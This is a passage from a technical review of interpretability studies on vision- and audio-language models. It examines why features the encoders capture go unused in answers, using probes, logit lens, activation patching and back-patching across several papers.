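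Three of the six tasks show a marked point in one image and four labelled points in another, and ask which of the four corresponds to the first. The match can be the same part of an animal, a part with the same function (such as a handle), or the same spot under different light or from another angle. To solve these tasks with the encoder, the researchers took the feature vector at each point and chose the option most similar to the reference:

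$$\hat{k} = \underset{k \in \{A,B,C,D\}}{\text{argmax}}\; \frac{v_{ref} \cdot v_k}{\lVert v_{ref}\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}$$

A fourth task asks for the odd one out among three or four images of objects, and the encoder's answer is the image whose overall vector is least similar to the others. A fifth asks which of two pictures matches the style of a third, and its readout compares how strongly the feature dimensions vary together across each picture. Only the sixth task, which asks which of two boxed objects is closer, needed a trained readout. Fu and colleagues trained it to estimate depth on a separate collection of indoor images.

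The table shows the results for DINOv2, in per cent. In the last column, the model received a blank image.

| Task | Guessing | Encoder readout | Model | Model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same part | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Same function | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Same spot | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Odd one out | 25 to 33 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |
| Art style | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
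| Closer object | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |

The other three encoders show the same drop, as do Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, three widely used models of the time. On most tasks, the models did about as well with a blank image as with the real one. They also chose each answer letter about as often in both cases. A preference for certain letters can explain scores below chance, because a model that nearly always answers "A" will do worse than guessing if "A" is rarely correct.

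Depth is a partial exception to the description of these models as near chance. All four models scored 62% to 66% on it, although they scored 59% to 62% with a blank image. Fu and colleagues say that accuracy drops least on depth, by 21.7 points on average. That drop is the smallest as a proportion of the encoder's score, but in percentage points the average drop for matching object parts was smaller, at about 15.

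DINOv2 was the best encoder on five tasks, but the multimodal model built on it wasn't the best on any. Fu and colleagues warn against judging an encoder by a multimodal model's answers. Their warning seems right, though the models' ranking means little on tasks where all four score close to chance. The warning also qualifies the finding in *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* that a language model made much less use of DINOv2's features than of SigLIP's. DINOv2 may capture the attribute well, but in a form that the language model hasn't learned to use.

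These readouts have an advantage on the matching tasks, because the researchers supply the five correct locations, so the readouts only have to compare the vectors there. The model has to find the marked points, link each to its letter, compare them across two images and produce the right letter. Location can't explain every gap, though, because the readouts for style and for the odd one out use whole images, and accuracy on those tasks still falls by about 22 points on average.

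### Following the features through the language model

To find where the information went, Fu and colleagues applied their readouts for matching and style to the connector and every language-model layer. The features generally remained as useful as before. The largest changes came in the final layer, where accuracy with DINOv2 dropped sharply for matching functions and for style. The researchers suggest that the last layer prioritizes producing text. This drop can't have caused the wrong answers, because it happens too late at the image tokens to affect them.

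*Hidden in plain sight* then tests prompt tuning, which adds a few trainable vectors before the question and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. With 1,000 labelled examples per task, one vector helped slightly, and five or ten helped little more. According to the project page, prompt tuning "helps some, but is not the answer". The small gain also weakens the idea that the models only needed to learn what the question meant, though a few vectors at the input can have only a limited effect on the model.

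Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the connector or the language model on 5,000 examples per task, with 16.7 million trainable parameters each time. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model raised accuracy more than fine-tuning either of the other two, although the gain was smaller on the odd-one-out task. On the matching tasks, it also increased the language model's attention to the marked points, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. This suggests that part of the original difficulty was finding the points, a step the encoder readout skips.

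The researchers also measured how closely the models' choice of letters matched the correct answers, using total variation distance. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in which the model chose letter $k$, and $q_k$ is the share in which that letter was correct, the distance is

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

The distance is 0 when the model's answers have the right share of each letter. For matching spots, fine-tuning the language model reduced the distance from 0.494 to 0.121, while fine-tuning the connector reduced it only to 0.364. Tuning the connector cut the distance from 0.386 to 0.105 for the odd one out and from 0.259 to 0.118 for style, although Fu and colleagues say that tuning the encoder or the connector does little to correct the preference for certain letters. A model can have a low distance without using the image, since random answers with the right share of each letter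 would score 0.

The fine-tuning results suggest that the language model is the bottleneck, but they don't prove it. Fine-tuning can teach a language model a new comparison, which would raise accuracy even if the original features were in a form that was hard to use. The stronger evidence is that the features stay readable at the image tokens while the answers hardly depend on the image.

### Where the two studies place the bottleneck

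The studies mostly agree that, for large, nearby objects, the encoder captures more than the answers reflect and the main failure occurs later in the model. Theodoridis and colleagues found information about the blinker at the answer position, but Fu and colleagues probed only the image tokens. So the best match among four points might never reach the answer position, or it might reach it and go unused. A probe on the answer position could distinguish these cases.

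It is also possible that the language model never computes the match. Each image token may describe its own point well without any hidden state representing "C is the best match", because the researchers make that comparison outside the model with a formula. The bicycle's direction raises a similar problem. A probe can read it more easily from the two halves of the image than from any single position, but the probe learns to combine the halves, and the language model would have to do that itself.

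The two studies reach different conclusions about small or distant objects. Fu and colleagues say that the encoder isn't the bottleneck and doubt that combining several encoders would help, but in the driving scenes, the gap between near and far objects appears inside the encoder. Both can be right, because the tasks in *Hidden in plain sight* don't vary object size, and Fu and colleagues accept that encoders still fall short of people at judging three-dimensional shape.

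Theodoridis and colleagues also attribute failures at long distances partly to the language model, because it doesn't compensate enough for poor features. This is reasonable for presence and count, since the readings improve inside the language model and might improve further. It is less convincing for a blinker 20 metres away, where even the probes on the two halves detect little in the encoder, although a finer probe might detect more.

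## How attributes reach the answer position, and what happens when they arrive late

The information that Fu and colleagues found in the image tokens can reach the answer position by two routes. The answer position can attend directly to the image or audio tokens. It can also get the information indirectly, by attending to question tokens that have already taken in information from the image or sound. The indirect route works only if the question comes after the image or sound.

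An attribute also takes multiple layers to reach the answer position. If it arrives near the top of the network, it can still determine a one-word answer, but there may be too few layers left for a question that requires another step, such as recalling a fact about the person in a photograph.

### Images mostly travel through the question

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, traced both routes in four LLaVA models by blocking attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time. They used six types of question about photographs, such as whether a door is made of wood or metal, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly. They measured the relative change in the probability of the answer, where $p_1$ is the normal probability and $p_2$ the probability with the block in place:

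$$p_c = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1} \times 100$$

In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, stopping the answer position from attending to the image barely changed the answer's probability for most question types. Stopping it from attending to the question in the middle layers lowered that probability by up to about 30%. Stopping the question from attending to the image had the largest effect, lowering the probability by about 60% on average in the first few layers (from 0.90 to 0.36, for example) and by about 21% around layer 10 for four of the six question types.

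The drop in the first layers came mostly from blocking patches outside the objects mentioned in the question, and the drop around layer 10 came mostly from blocking patches that show those objects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the question's tokens first receive general information about the image and later the relevant details. Background patches usually outnumber object patches, so the early result may partly reflect how much of the image was blocked. That can't explain the later result, because blocking the object patches had the larger effect even though there are usually fewer of them.

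They also applied the logit lens to the answer position. Around the middle layers, the probability of the correct word in lower case (such as "wood") rose from nearly zero to between 20% and 70%, depending on the question type. It then fell back to nearly zero as the capitalised form ("Wood") took over. The model's choice had not changed, but the attribute would seem to vanish in the late layers to someone who tracked only the lower-case form, or to arrive late to someone who tracked only the capitalised one.

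### Details need the direct route

Longer answers use both routes. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) asked a much larger model, InternVL2-76B, to "describe the image" for each of 80 photographs. A separate language model compared the objects in the normal description with those in a description produced under a block, and computed an F1 score, which is 1 when the two lists match. The comparison is noisy, so even a nearly unaffected description scores only about 0.8.

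When the researchers stopped the generated words from attending to the image, the score was 0.4. The model could still name a pigeon or a cat, using what the prompt's tokens had taken in from the image, but it missed the bagel under the pigeon and the toothpaste beside the cat. When they instead stopped the prompt's tokens from attending to the image, the score was 0. This zero is less informative because the model apologised for having no access to images instead of describing anything. The model may need the prompt's tokens partly to detect that an image is present.

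Kaduri and colleagues then tested what information the prompt's tokens had retained. They saved the hidden states from the "describe the image" run and asked new yes-or-no questions, letting the model use only some of those states. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and guessing would give 50%. The selected image tokens are those that received the most attention in each layer.

| What the model could use | Existence | Count | Colour | Scene | Celebrity |
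|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole image, processed afresh | 98.3 | 81.7 | 86.7 | 83.5 | 83.2 |
| Prompt tokens only | 56.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 73.5 | 70.0 |
| 2% of image tokens only | 65.0 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 52.1 |
| Prompt tokens and 5% of image tokens | 91.7 | 85.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 79.4 |

The prompt's tokens held the type of scene and often a celebrity's identity, but nothing usable about counts or colours. Colour might still take the indirect route under other conditions. Here, the model processed the prompt before it received the question about colour, so nothing yet indicated which object's colour would matter. In the LLaVA experiments, the question itself named the object.

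The depth at which the transfer happens also varies. InternVL2-76B described images almost normally when other tokens could attend to the image only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the network. LLaVA-1.5-13B transferred most of the information it needed by about layer 10 of 40. The models and tasks both differ, so it isn't clear which explains the difference in depth.

### Gradual and abrupt transfer of sound

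The evidence on sound is less consistent. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni 3B on questions about videos with sound. Blocking the question's attention to the video and sound caused large drops in the middle layers, while blocking the last token's attention to them changed almost nothing. In contrast, *AudioLens* found that the last token relied heavily on direct attention to the sound in three audio models. The prompts may explain part of the difference, because the shortest ones in *AudioLens* have few words through which information could reach the last token indirectly.

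Chen and colleagues used activation patching to find the layer at which information from the audio reaches the text tokens. They ran five models on the SAKURA clips with silence in place of the sound, then replaced the hidden states of all text tokens at one layer with those from the run with real sound. The audio tokens still came from the silent input. If this restores the answer, the text tokens at that layer must already hold what the model needs from the recording.

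In DeSTA2 and DeSTA2.5, recovery rose gradually and levelled off after layer 15 for most attributes. In Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, it stayed near zero through the early layers and then rose abruptly somewhere between layers 18 and 31. Recovery peaked earlier in Voxtral than in the other models, especially for emotion and gender.

DeSTA2's gradual curve may have a simpler cause. If the restored text tokens include the transcript that the model receives, restoring them would bring back its words from the first layer onward. This would matter most for identifying the language.

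Chen and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models process text and sound separately for most of the network, and suggest saving computation by treating the early layers as text processors. The experiment supports only part of this. It shows that little of the information needed for the answer has moved into the text tokens by the end of the early layers, but those layers may still be doing necessary work on the audio tokens.

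When the researchers restored one text token at a time, recovery was highest in every model at the last token, which they call a bottleneck. High recovery there is partly guaranteed, since patching this token at the last layer always restores the answer. Restoring single tokens also underestimates the indirect route. If five words of the question each carried part of the information about a voice, restoring any one of them might recover little. Even so, the answer options sometimes had an effect of their own in the middle layers, for animal sounds in the Qwen models and for spoken language in DeSTA and Voxtral, so the last token isn't the only place where sound enters the text.

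Zhang and colleagues' maps, like those of Chen and colleagues, cover only correct answers. When an attribute fails to influence the answer, it may have stalled on the usual route, or the model may have used a different route.

### Attention to the right part of the image

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used attention weights to test whether models attend to the right part of an image when they answer incorrectly. They first compared text and image tokens by relative attention per token, which is the average attention that tokens of one kind receive divided by the average over the whole input. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, image tokens scored lower than text tokens in every layer, but their score rose with depth.

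The researchers then used images in which people had drawn boxes around the evidence for the answer. In deep layers, the models paid much more attention to the boxed patches than to other patches, even when they answered incorrectly.

Layers were compared by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen evidence patch receives more attention than a randomly chosen patch elsewhere. Random attention would score 50%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average attention over the first half of the layers scored 59.4%, and over the second half 79.5%. In Gemma 3 27B, the scores were 55.4% and 68.1%. Selecting the best tenth of the layers and removing noise raised the score to 85.2% for Qwen and 81.2% for Gemma.

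Their intervention turns this attention into a change to the image. It takes the attention from the selected layers, smooths it into a mask $e$ with values between 0 and 1, and darkens the pixels that received little attention:

$$\text{new pixel} = (0.5 + 0.5\,e) \times \text{old pixel}$$

The model then answers again from the altered image. Liu and colleagues tested this on four question sets covering documents, receipts, infographics and text in photographs. The share of exactly correct answers rose in all eight models, by 3.6 to 11.1 percentage points. Telling the models to pay attention to the evidence changed that share by less than one point.

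Four of the models, from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 families, used a mask made from Qwen2.5-VL's attention because extracting their own attention caused memory problems. Their gains show that a good mask helps, but not that these models had attended to the right region. The four Qwen and Gemma models used masks made from their own attention and gained 4.6 to 6.5 points.

The researchers conclude that the models perceive the evidence and fail to use it. But attention to a region doesn't prove that the model extracted the attribute there. Leaving out the separate heads, attention adds this to the hidden state at position $i$:

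$$\text{attention}_i^{(l)} = \sum_j a_{ij}\, W h_j^{(l-1)}$$

The weight $a_{ij}$ determines how much patch $j$ contributes, and the matrix $W$ determines which information is copied from it. A model could give all its attention to the total on a receipt and still copy only the fact that a number is there. The digits might also be missing from $h_j$ because the encoder never resolved them. In both cases, the attention map would still show the model attending to the right place.

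The gains from darkening don't establish whether the original error arose in the encoder or later, because the altered image passes through the encoder again. The encoder may represent the evidence better with less clutter around it, in which case the original error was at least partly an encoding failure. Probing for the attribute at the attended patches would help separate these explanations. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the right details of altered pictures, such as animals with three legs, but still answered wrongly, while probes indicated that the encoders had captured the relevant information.

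A model can attend heavily to the right input while its attention to another input makes the answer worse. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* tested models on clips in which picture and sound conflicted. Blocking attention from the generated words to the picture in deep layers improved the models' descriptions of the sound.

### Why a late entity can't trigger a fact

Suppose a model is shown a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asked which country the glacier is in. The model has to recognise the glacier and then recall a fact about it. In text models, MLPs in the early layers do much of this recall at the name's tokens. When the name is in the prompt, these layers can add "Argentina" to the hidden state almost at once.

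When the input is a photograph, the model has no name to start from. Suppose the MLP in layer 6 links a glacier to Argentina, but the model recognises the glacier only at layer 18. By then, layer 6 has already run without that identification, and it does not run again in the same pass. Later layers can supply the country only if they also store it. If they don't, the model may name the glacier correctly but put it in the wrong country.

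The idea comes from research on text models. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) studied questions that need two facts in sequence and proposed that models get some of them wrong because they find the first fact after the layers that could supply the second. Its test, called back-patching, copies a hidden state from a late layer into an earlier layer of a second run, so that the early layers can process it. This often produced the correct answer.

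### The same fact from a name and from a photograph

In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the problem in images. Their dataset, PopVQA, has 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos, with at least two factual questions about each subject. They kept only subjects that the model could name from the picture, then asked each question once with the picture and once with the name.

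| Model | Subjects named | Picture | Name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 27.6% | 45.3% | 17.7 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with CLIP | 844 | 21.6% | 37.8% | 16.3 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with SigLIP | 660 | 20.1% | 37.7% | 17.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 53.4% | 65.6% | 12.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 43.3% | 47.6% | 4.3 |

This design rules out the explanations that the model failed to recognise the subjects or that it lost the facts when it learned to handle images, because the same model answers both versions. When asked for a person's spouse or parent, the models often gave the name of the person in the picture, which also fits late arrival.

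To find out when the identity leaves the image tokens, Cohen and colleagues asked the model to name the subject of one picture and replaced its image tokens at a chosen layer with those from another picture. If the model names the new subject, the later layers must still be using the image tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model named the new subject in every case when the tokens were replaced at layers up to 14, and the answer switched back to the original at about layer 20 of 32. In the two LLaVA-MORE models, the switch came at about layers 17 and 24. The answer therefore depends on information that leaves the image tokens after the middle of the network.

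Another experiment appears to contradict the account. The researchers froze the image tokens at an early layer, which prevented any further processing of them up to layer 20. With the tokens frozen from the start, LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP still named almost half of its subjects, and the CLIP version named more than 30%. If late recognition causes the gap, the gap should be smaller for subjects the model can still name after early freezing. It was slightly larger, at 18.2 points against 15.4 with CLIP and 18.3 against 17.0 with SigLIP.

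Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity is available early in these cases but reaches the question's tokens too late. But their test may not show this early availability, because a frozen image token may hold only the visual features of a face, which later layers turn into a name at other positions. Both groups of subjects would then become recognisable at about the same depth.

The comparison also depends on how one measures the gap. Given the name, the models are more accurate on the subjects that survive early freezing, so their accuracy on those subjects has further to fall. As a proportion of accuracy with the name, the loss with CLIP is 41% for those subjects and 45% for the others. With SigLIP, it is 44% and 50%. By this measure the gap is slightly smaller for the early group, as the account predicts.

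### Supplying the missing step

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, compared 14 vision-language models with text-only counterparts or, where none existed, with the same model given text. They too discarded pictures that the model couldn't identify, and used 1,000 factual questions per model. Eleven models did worse with the picture. The table shows percentages for six of the 14. In the last two columns, the prompt asked the model to reason before answering, and for pictures this included describing and identifying the subject.

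| Model | Name | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |

They then trained probes on the question's tokens to identify which of 50 ImageNet categories a picture showed. In the three LLaVA models tested, accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle-to-late ones. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had little or no gap, accuracy was high from the start. The questions differed between pictures, so their wording might have helped the probes, but this can't explain why only the LLaVA probes did poorly in the early layers.

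An estimate of each layer's influence showed the same split. When text models answered from a name, early layers at the name and later layers at the last token both influenced the answer. With pictures, both sites also mattered in Gemma and Qwen, but only the last-token site mattered in the LLaVA models.

As a causal test, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions per LLaVA model that the text model answered correctly and the LLaVA model got wrong. They saved the outputs of the text model's early MLPs at the subject's name and copied them into the LLaVA model. This corrected 35% of the answers on average. Copying the same outputs to random positions corrected 16%, and back-patching the LLaVA model's own image tokens corrected 13%.

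The 35% shows that the LLaVA models can use the missing facts when these are supplied. It is weaker evidence that timing caused the failure, because the copied outputs may already contain "Argentina". The method also used the position that most favoured the text model's answer, and the researchers reported the best-performing range of layers. Back-patching, which tests timing more directly because it adds nothing from another model, helped least.

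Reasoning in words is another way around the problem. Once the model has written the subject's name, the name is a text token that passes through every layer from the first, including those that recall facts. With reasoning, Pixtral-12B gained 12 points when the subject was pictured and 4 when it was named, which closed the gap between the two. But Gemma 3 12B had no gap to close and still gained 6 points with pictures and 1 with names, so some of the benefit must have another source, perhaps the details that the model extracts while describing the picture.

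### Which questions late arrival affects

A model doesn't need to recall a stored fact to report a plain attribute, so late arrival should do less harm. In the driving scenes, the side of the blinker became readable only in the middle of the language model, but Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL answered perfectly. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) found a similar contrast by presenting written questions as images. Ovis2.5-9B's score fell by 1.0 point on perception, 9.4 on reasoning and 15.7 on knowledge. The benchmark measures only answers, so it can't show that timing caused the drops.

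Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) studied attributes as well as facts in *Same Task, Different Circuits*. They built five tasks in matching image and text versions: counting objects, doing arithmetic, naming the colour of an object in a given place, recalling facts and judging whether a scene is happy or sad. In Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B, they identified the smallest set of attention heads and MLP neurons that preserved over 80% of the model's performance on each version of each task.

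The image and text sets had only 18% of their components in common on average. The researchers then exchanged parts of the sets between the image and text versions. Exchanging the components that process the question or produce the answer made little difference, but exchanging those that process the image or its text equivalent seriously harmed performance. Differences in how the models handle the question or choose the final word are therefore unlikely to explain why they do worse on images.

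The researchers then back-patched the image tokens, whose states most closely resemble their text equivalents in late layers. This closed an average of about a third of the accuracy gap between images and text across tasks and models. That is better than the result for the LLaVA models, but the models, tasks and measures all differ.

Back-patching also sends the image tokens through some layers twice, so the benefit could come from extra processing as well as from earlier availability. Back-patching the text version can help separate these effects, because text tokens get the same extra processing but were already available early.

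*AudioLens* found lower accuracy for attributes with later critical layers. Nikankin and colleagues' back-patching method could also test whether late arrival causes this, because applying it to the audio tokens would make an attribute available earlier.

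## Why models ignore attributes they have encoded

A use failure can arise because something else outweighs the attribute, or because the attribute is encoded in a form that the later layers can't turn into the right word. Peng and Nuchged looked for use failures in how audio-language models handle prosody, the pitch, timing and loudness of speech. Their paper, *Represented but Ignored*, follows prosody from the encoder to the answer, then edits hidden states to see whether the answer changes.

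### From the encoder to the answer

The study tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Phi-4-multimodal, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio on three collections of speech. In IViE, people read the same short sentences as questions and as statements. In CREMA-D and VESUS, actors say the same sentences in happy, sad, angry and neutral voices. The words match, so only the voice distinguishes the recordings, except in one of the three IViE sentence pairs, which also changes a pronoun ("We live in Ealing" and "You live in Ealing?").

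Peng and Nuchged made three checks:

1. Linear probes on the encoder and connector tested whether the contrast reaches the language model.
2. The logit lens at the answer position tested whether the language model's hidden states favour the right label.
3. Two text-only conditions gave the model's answers a scale. In one, the model received only the transcript. In the other, it also received a written cue such as "(asking a question)".

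The third check uses recall $R$, the share of clips in a class that the model labels correctly:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{R_{audio} - R_{transcript}}{R_{cue} - R_{transcript}}$$

For example, on a supplementary collection of emotional speech, Audio Flamingo 3's recall was 20.7% from the transcript, 68.0% from the audio and 99.1% from the transcript with a cue. Its recovery was (68.0 − 20.7)/(99.1 − 20.7) = 60%.

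The researchers call a failure underuse when the lens favours the right label but recovery is well below 100%. The table shows recovery and their diagnosis for the three main collections.

| Model | Intonation (IViE) | Emotion (CREMA-D) | Emotion (VESUS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36%, underuse | 48%, underuse | 24%, partly misinterpreted |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31%, underuse | 23%, lost before the language model | 16%, lost before the language model |
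| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30%, underuse | 92%, close to the written cue | 43%, underuse |
| DeSTA2.5 | 0%, complete underuse | excluded (in its training data) | 59%, underuse |

The diagnosis is underuse in seven of the eleven cases. The recovery figures for intonation may be too high, because they count only questions. If any audio made a model answer "question" more often, its recall would rise even if it did not use intonation.

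Phi-4's result on CREMA-D doesn't fit its label well. A probe identified the emotion with 84% accuracy in the middle of the encoder but only 54% at the connector, slightly below the result for an untrained encoder. A probe late in the language model found 0.93 bits of usable information about emotion, out of a possible 2, so that information must have passed through the connector in a form that the probe there missed. The lens reading was weak at that late layer, which suggests that Phi-4 holds information about emotion that its output matrix barely picks up.

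DeSTA2.5 also behaves oddly on intonation, calling every clip a statement even though a probe on its late hidden states separates questions from statements perfectly. A probe at the connector scored only 76%. If DeSTA2.5 receives a written transcript, as DeSTA2 does, question marks in the transcript could explain why the later probe does better. The model would then be failing to use punctuation as well as intonation.

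### Pushing answers in one direction

Peng and Nuchged tested whether the prosody information can affect the answer by editing the hidden state at the answer position, in the layer where the lens reading peaked. They split emotion into two contrasts, happy against sad and neutral against angry, which gave 18 combinations of model and contrast. For each combination, they added $\alpha$ times the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes. All 18 edits moved the score towards the intended answer.

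They also copied in the hidden state from a matched clip of the opposite class. Every copy shifted the score as predicted, in both directions. The same copy at layer 1 had almost no effect in the two models they tested this way. The late hidden states at the answer position therefore influence the answer.

The edits could also change the model's answer. On CREMA-D, when choosing between angry and neutral, Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 36.6% of angry clips before the edits, 75.9% at $\alpha = 1$ and 100% at $\alpha = 2$. Recall reached 100% in 15 of the 18 combinations.

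But the edit adds the same vector to every clip, so it pushes neutral clips towards "angry" too, and if the push is strong enough, the model labels some of them angry. A model that called every clip angry would have perfect recall for anger but only 50% accuracy. The researchers accept that the recovery is directional and doesn't selectively restore correct answers. Reporting accuracy for both classes at each strength would show how much of the gain is real.

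In some cases the problem may be little more than a misplaced threshold. Copying in the hidden state from a matched question raised DeSTA2.5's score for "question" relative to "statement" by 7.15. Its scores evidently differ a lot between questions and statements, but its bias towards "statement" is even larger. Adding the average difference between the two classes never made DeSTA2.5 identify a question correctly, even at $\alpha = 8$, so this average seems to miss most of what separates them.

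DeSTA2.5's lens reading for emotion on VESUS peaks at the last of the model's 32 layers, where the lens gives the model's own scores. No later layer could have overridden the emotion, so the scores probably rank the clips fairly well but are too high for some labels.

The researchers then tried a more selective edit with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few learned features. Between 33 and 102 features accounted for 95% of the estimated effect on each contrast. Editing only these features raised recall to at least 99% in 17 of the 18 combinations, including DeSTA2.5 on intonation. Some emotion features correlated with variation in loudness, at up to 0.73. Like the earlier edit, this one pushes every clip the same way, so it has the same limit.

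### Outweighed or unusable

Let $m$ be the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one. As a simplification, it has two parts:

$$m = e + c$$

Here $e$ is what the attribute contributes and $c$ is what everything else contributes. If $e = 1$ and $c = -3$, the model answers wrongly because everything else outweighs the attribute. If $e = 0$ and $c = -3$, it also answers wrongly, but the attribute never affected the scores. A probe can succeed in both cases.

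Setting $c = 0$ removes the competing influence and distinguishes the two models, because the first then answers correctly and the second can only guess. Another test is to shift the model's general preference for one answer and see whether accuracy changes. If the attribute affects the answer but is outweighed, then at some level of preference the model should answer "yes" more often when "yes" is correct than when "no" is correct.

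The earlier results for Kimi-Audio on gradual changes in sound look like the second case. Rewording the question changed how often it answered "increase" but left its accuracy near chance, so the extra "increase" answers were split almost equally between increasing and decreasing clips. For volume, this happened even though a probe could still detect the change at the last layer.

### Text that contradicts the sound

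In *Beyond Text Following*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five audio models about recordings paired with false written descriptions, such as a continuous alarm with the statement that the sound is not constant. They then removed the competing influence of the text by repeating each question with the recording alone. They counted a sample as a reversal if the model preferred the answer supported by the sound without the description, but the answer supported by the text with it.

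The table shows averages over the five models, in per cent.

| Task | Correct with false text | Correct without text | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about sounds | 18.2 | 85.0 | 69.3 |
| Vocal sounds, such as coughs | 14.4 | 75.9 | 73.1 |
| Emotion | 5.0 | 48.9 | 56.6 |
| What the speaker said | 34.4 | 96.5 | 57.5 |

In 64.1% of all samples, removing the text restored the correct answer. These reversals would not be so common if the models had been unable to recognise the sounds. For three of the tasks, this is strong evidence that the text outweighed the sound.

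The evidence that false text causes the errors is much weaker for emotion. Dividing the share of answers that reversed when the text was removed by the share that followed the text gives a reversal rate of about 62% for emotion, compared with 85% to 90% for the other tasks. A model that couldn't recognise emotion at all would still rank the correct label above the false one about half the time without the text, so many of the emotion errors would probably have occurred anyway.

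Gao and colleagues also used activation patching on samples that the models answered correctly without the text. Copying the answer position's hidden state from the run without text into the run with it restored the correct answer in 81% of cases, but in only 50% for emotion. The effect appeared in the middle-to-late layers. Copying hidden states at the audio positions did not restore the correct answer, which the researchers take as evidence that the difference doesn't lie in perception.

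That last result is guaranteed in the prompts they show, because the sound comes before the false text. The audio positions can't attend to the text, so their hidden states are the same in both runs and copying them changes nothing. The prompt order does support their conclusion in another way, because the false text can't have altered how the model encoded the sound.

Probes gave further support in one model, Qwen2-Audio, on one task, identifying vocal sounds. Probes could identify the sound from late hidden states with about 89% accuracy, both in runs with the false text and in runs without it. A probe trained on one kind of run and tested on the other scored 8.7%. Random guessing among the six sounds would score about 17%, so the transferred probe was probably picking the sound named in the text. It seems to have learned to read the answer the model was about to give.

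This competing text was written, and spoken words are harder to remove without changing the voice. Playing the VoxParadox clips backwards came close to doing this, and the rise in accuracy suggests that spoken words can outweigh the voice too. But contradictory words can't explain most of the underuse in *Represented but Ignored*, because the sentences in VESUS are emotionally neutral. Contradictory words may explain some of the underuse of intonation, since "He is on the lilo" has the word order of a statement even when someone says it as a question.

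### Pictures that contradict the sound

*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* studied competition between audio and visual input. It had models describe the sights and sounds in 500 video clips, half of which had a soundtrack from another video. A separate language model scored the descriptions. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B scored 60% on sound when the soundtrack matched the picture but 23% when it didn't.

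On the mismatched clips, the words that the logit lens found at the audio positions scored 61.4%. This isn't directly comparable to the description's 23%, because the lens produced many words across many positions, while the description was only a few sentences long. Scoring the lens words against a different clip's sounds would show how much of the 61.4% comes from having so many words to match.

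The blocking experiment is better evidence that the model had encoded the sound in a usable form. Stopping the generated words from attending to the picture in the last layers improved the score for sound by about 50% in relative terms. Without a usable encoding, blocking the picture shouldn't have helped. Blocking the sound didn't improve descriptions of the picture, so the gain doesn't simply come from giving the model less to process.

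The researchers suspect that the bias comes from the vision-language model underlying the audio-visual model. They gave Qwen2.5-VL the picture without the sound and compared its next-word predictions with the words Qwen2.5-Omni had used to describe sounds. Qwen2.5-VL's top prediction matched 66% of these words, and its top three predictions included 85% of them.

This comparison overstates the influence of the picture, because the vision model also received the words Qwen2.5-Omni had already written. After "the sound of a helicopter flying over", the next few words are easy to predict without the picture. Similar predictions from the two models also don't show where the bias came from. Training audio-visual models from different starting points on the same data would test that, but the study only compared models that were already trained.

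### A preferred answer in the last layers

Encoded evidence can compete with a model's preferred answer as well as with other inputs. In *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that VideoLLaMA 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, settles on a preferred answer in its late layers whatever the evidence. They used the AVHBench question set to ask whether the sound and picture in a clip matched, and trained three versions of the model with increasingly strict ways of linking the two.

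The training changed how often the model said "yes" but not how often it was right:

| Version | Said "yes" when "yes" was correct | Said "yes" when "no" was correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.5% | 55.9% | 49.8% |
| Second | 46.9% | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| Third | 35.1% | 34.8% | 50.2% |

In all three versions, the top answer under the logit lens stabilized at around layer 25.5, near the end of the network. When the researchers disabled attention heads one at a time in the original model, 21 heads in layers 15 to 18 seemed to help with conflicting clips. They conclude that the model detects the conflict and a later preference overrides it.

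The table points to a different explanation, which is that VideoLLaMA 2 may never compute whether sound and picture match. The preference moved by about 20 percentage points, but the model never answered "yes" noticeably more often when the two matched. By the test above, whether they matched seems never to have affected the scores. If the model doesn't compute the match, it has no information about it for a preference to override.

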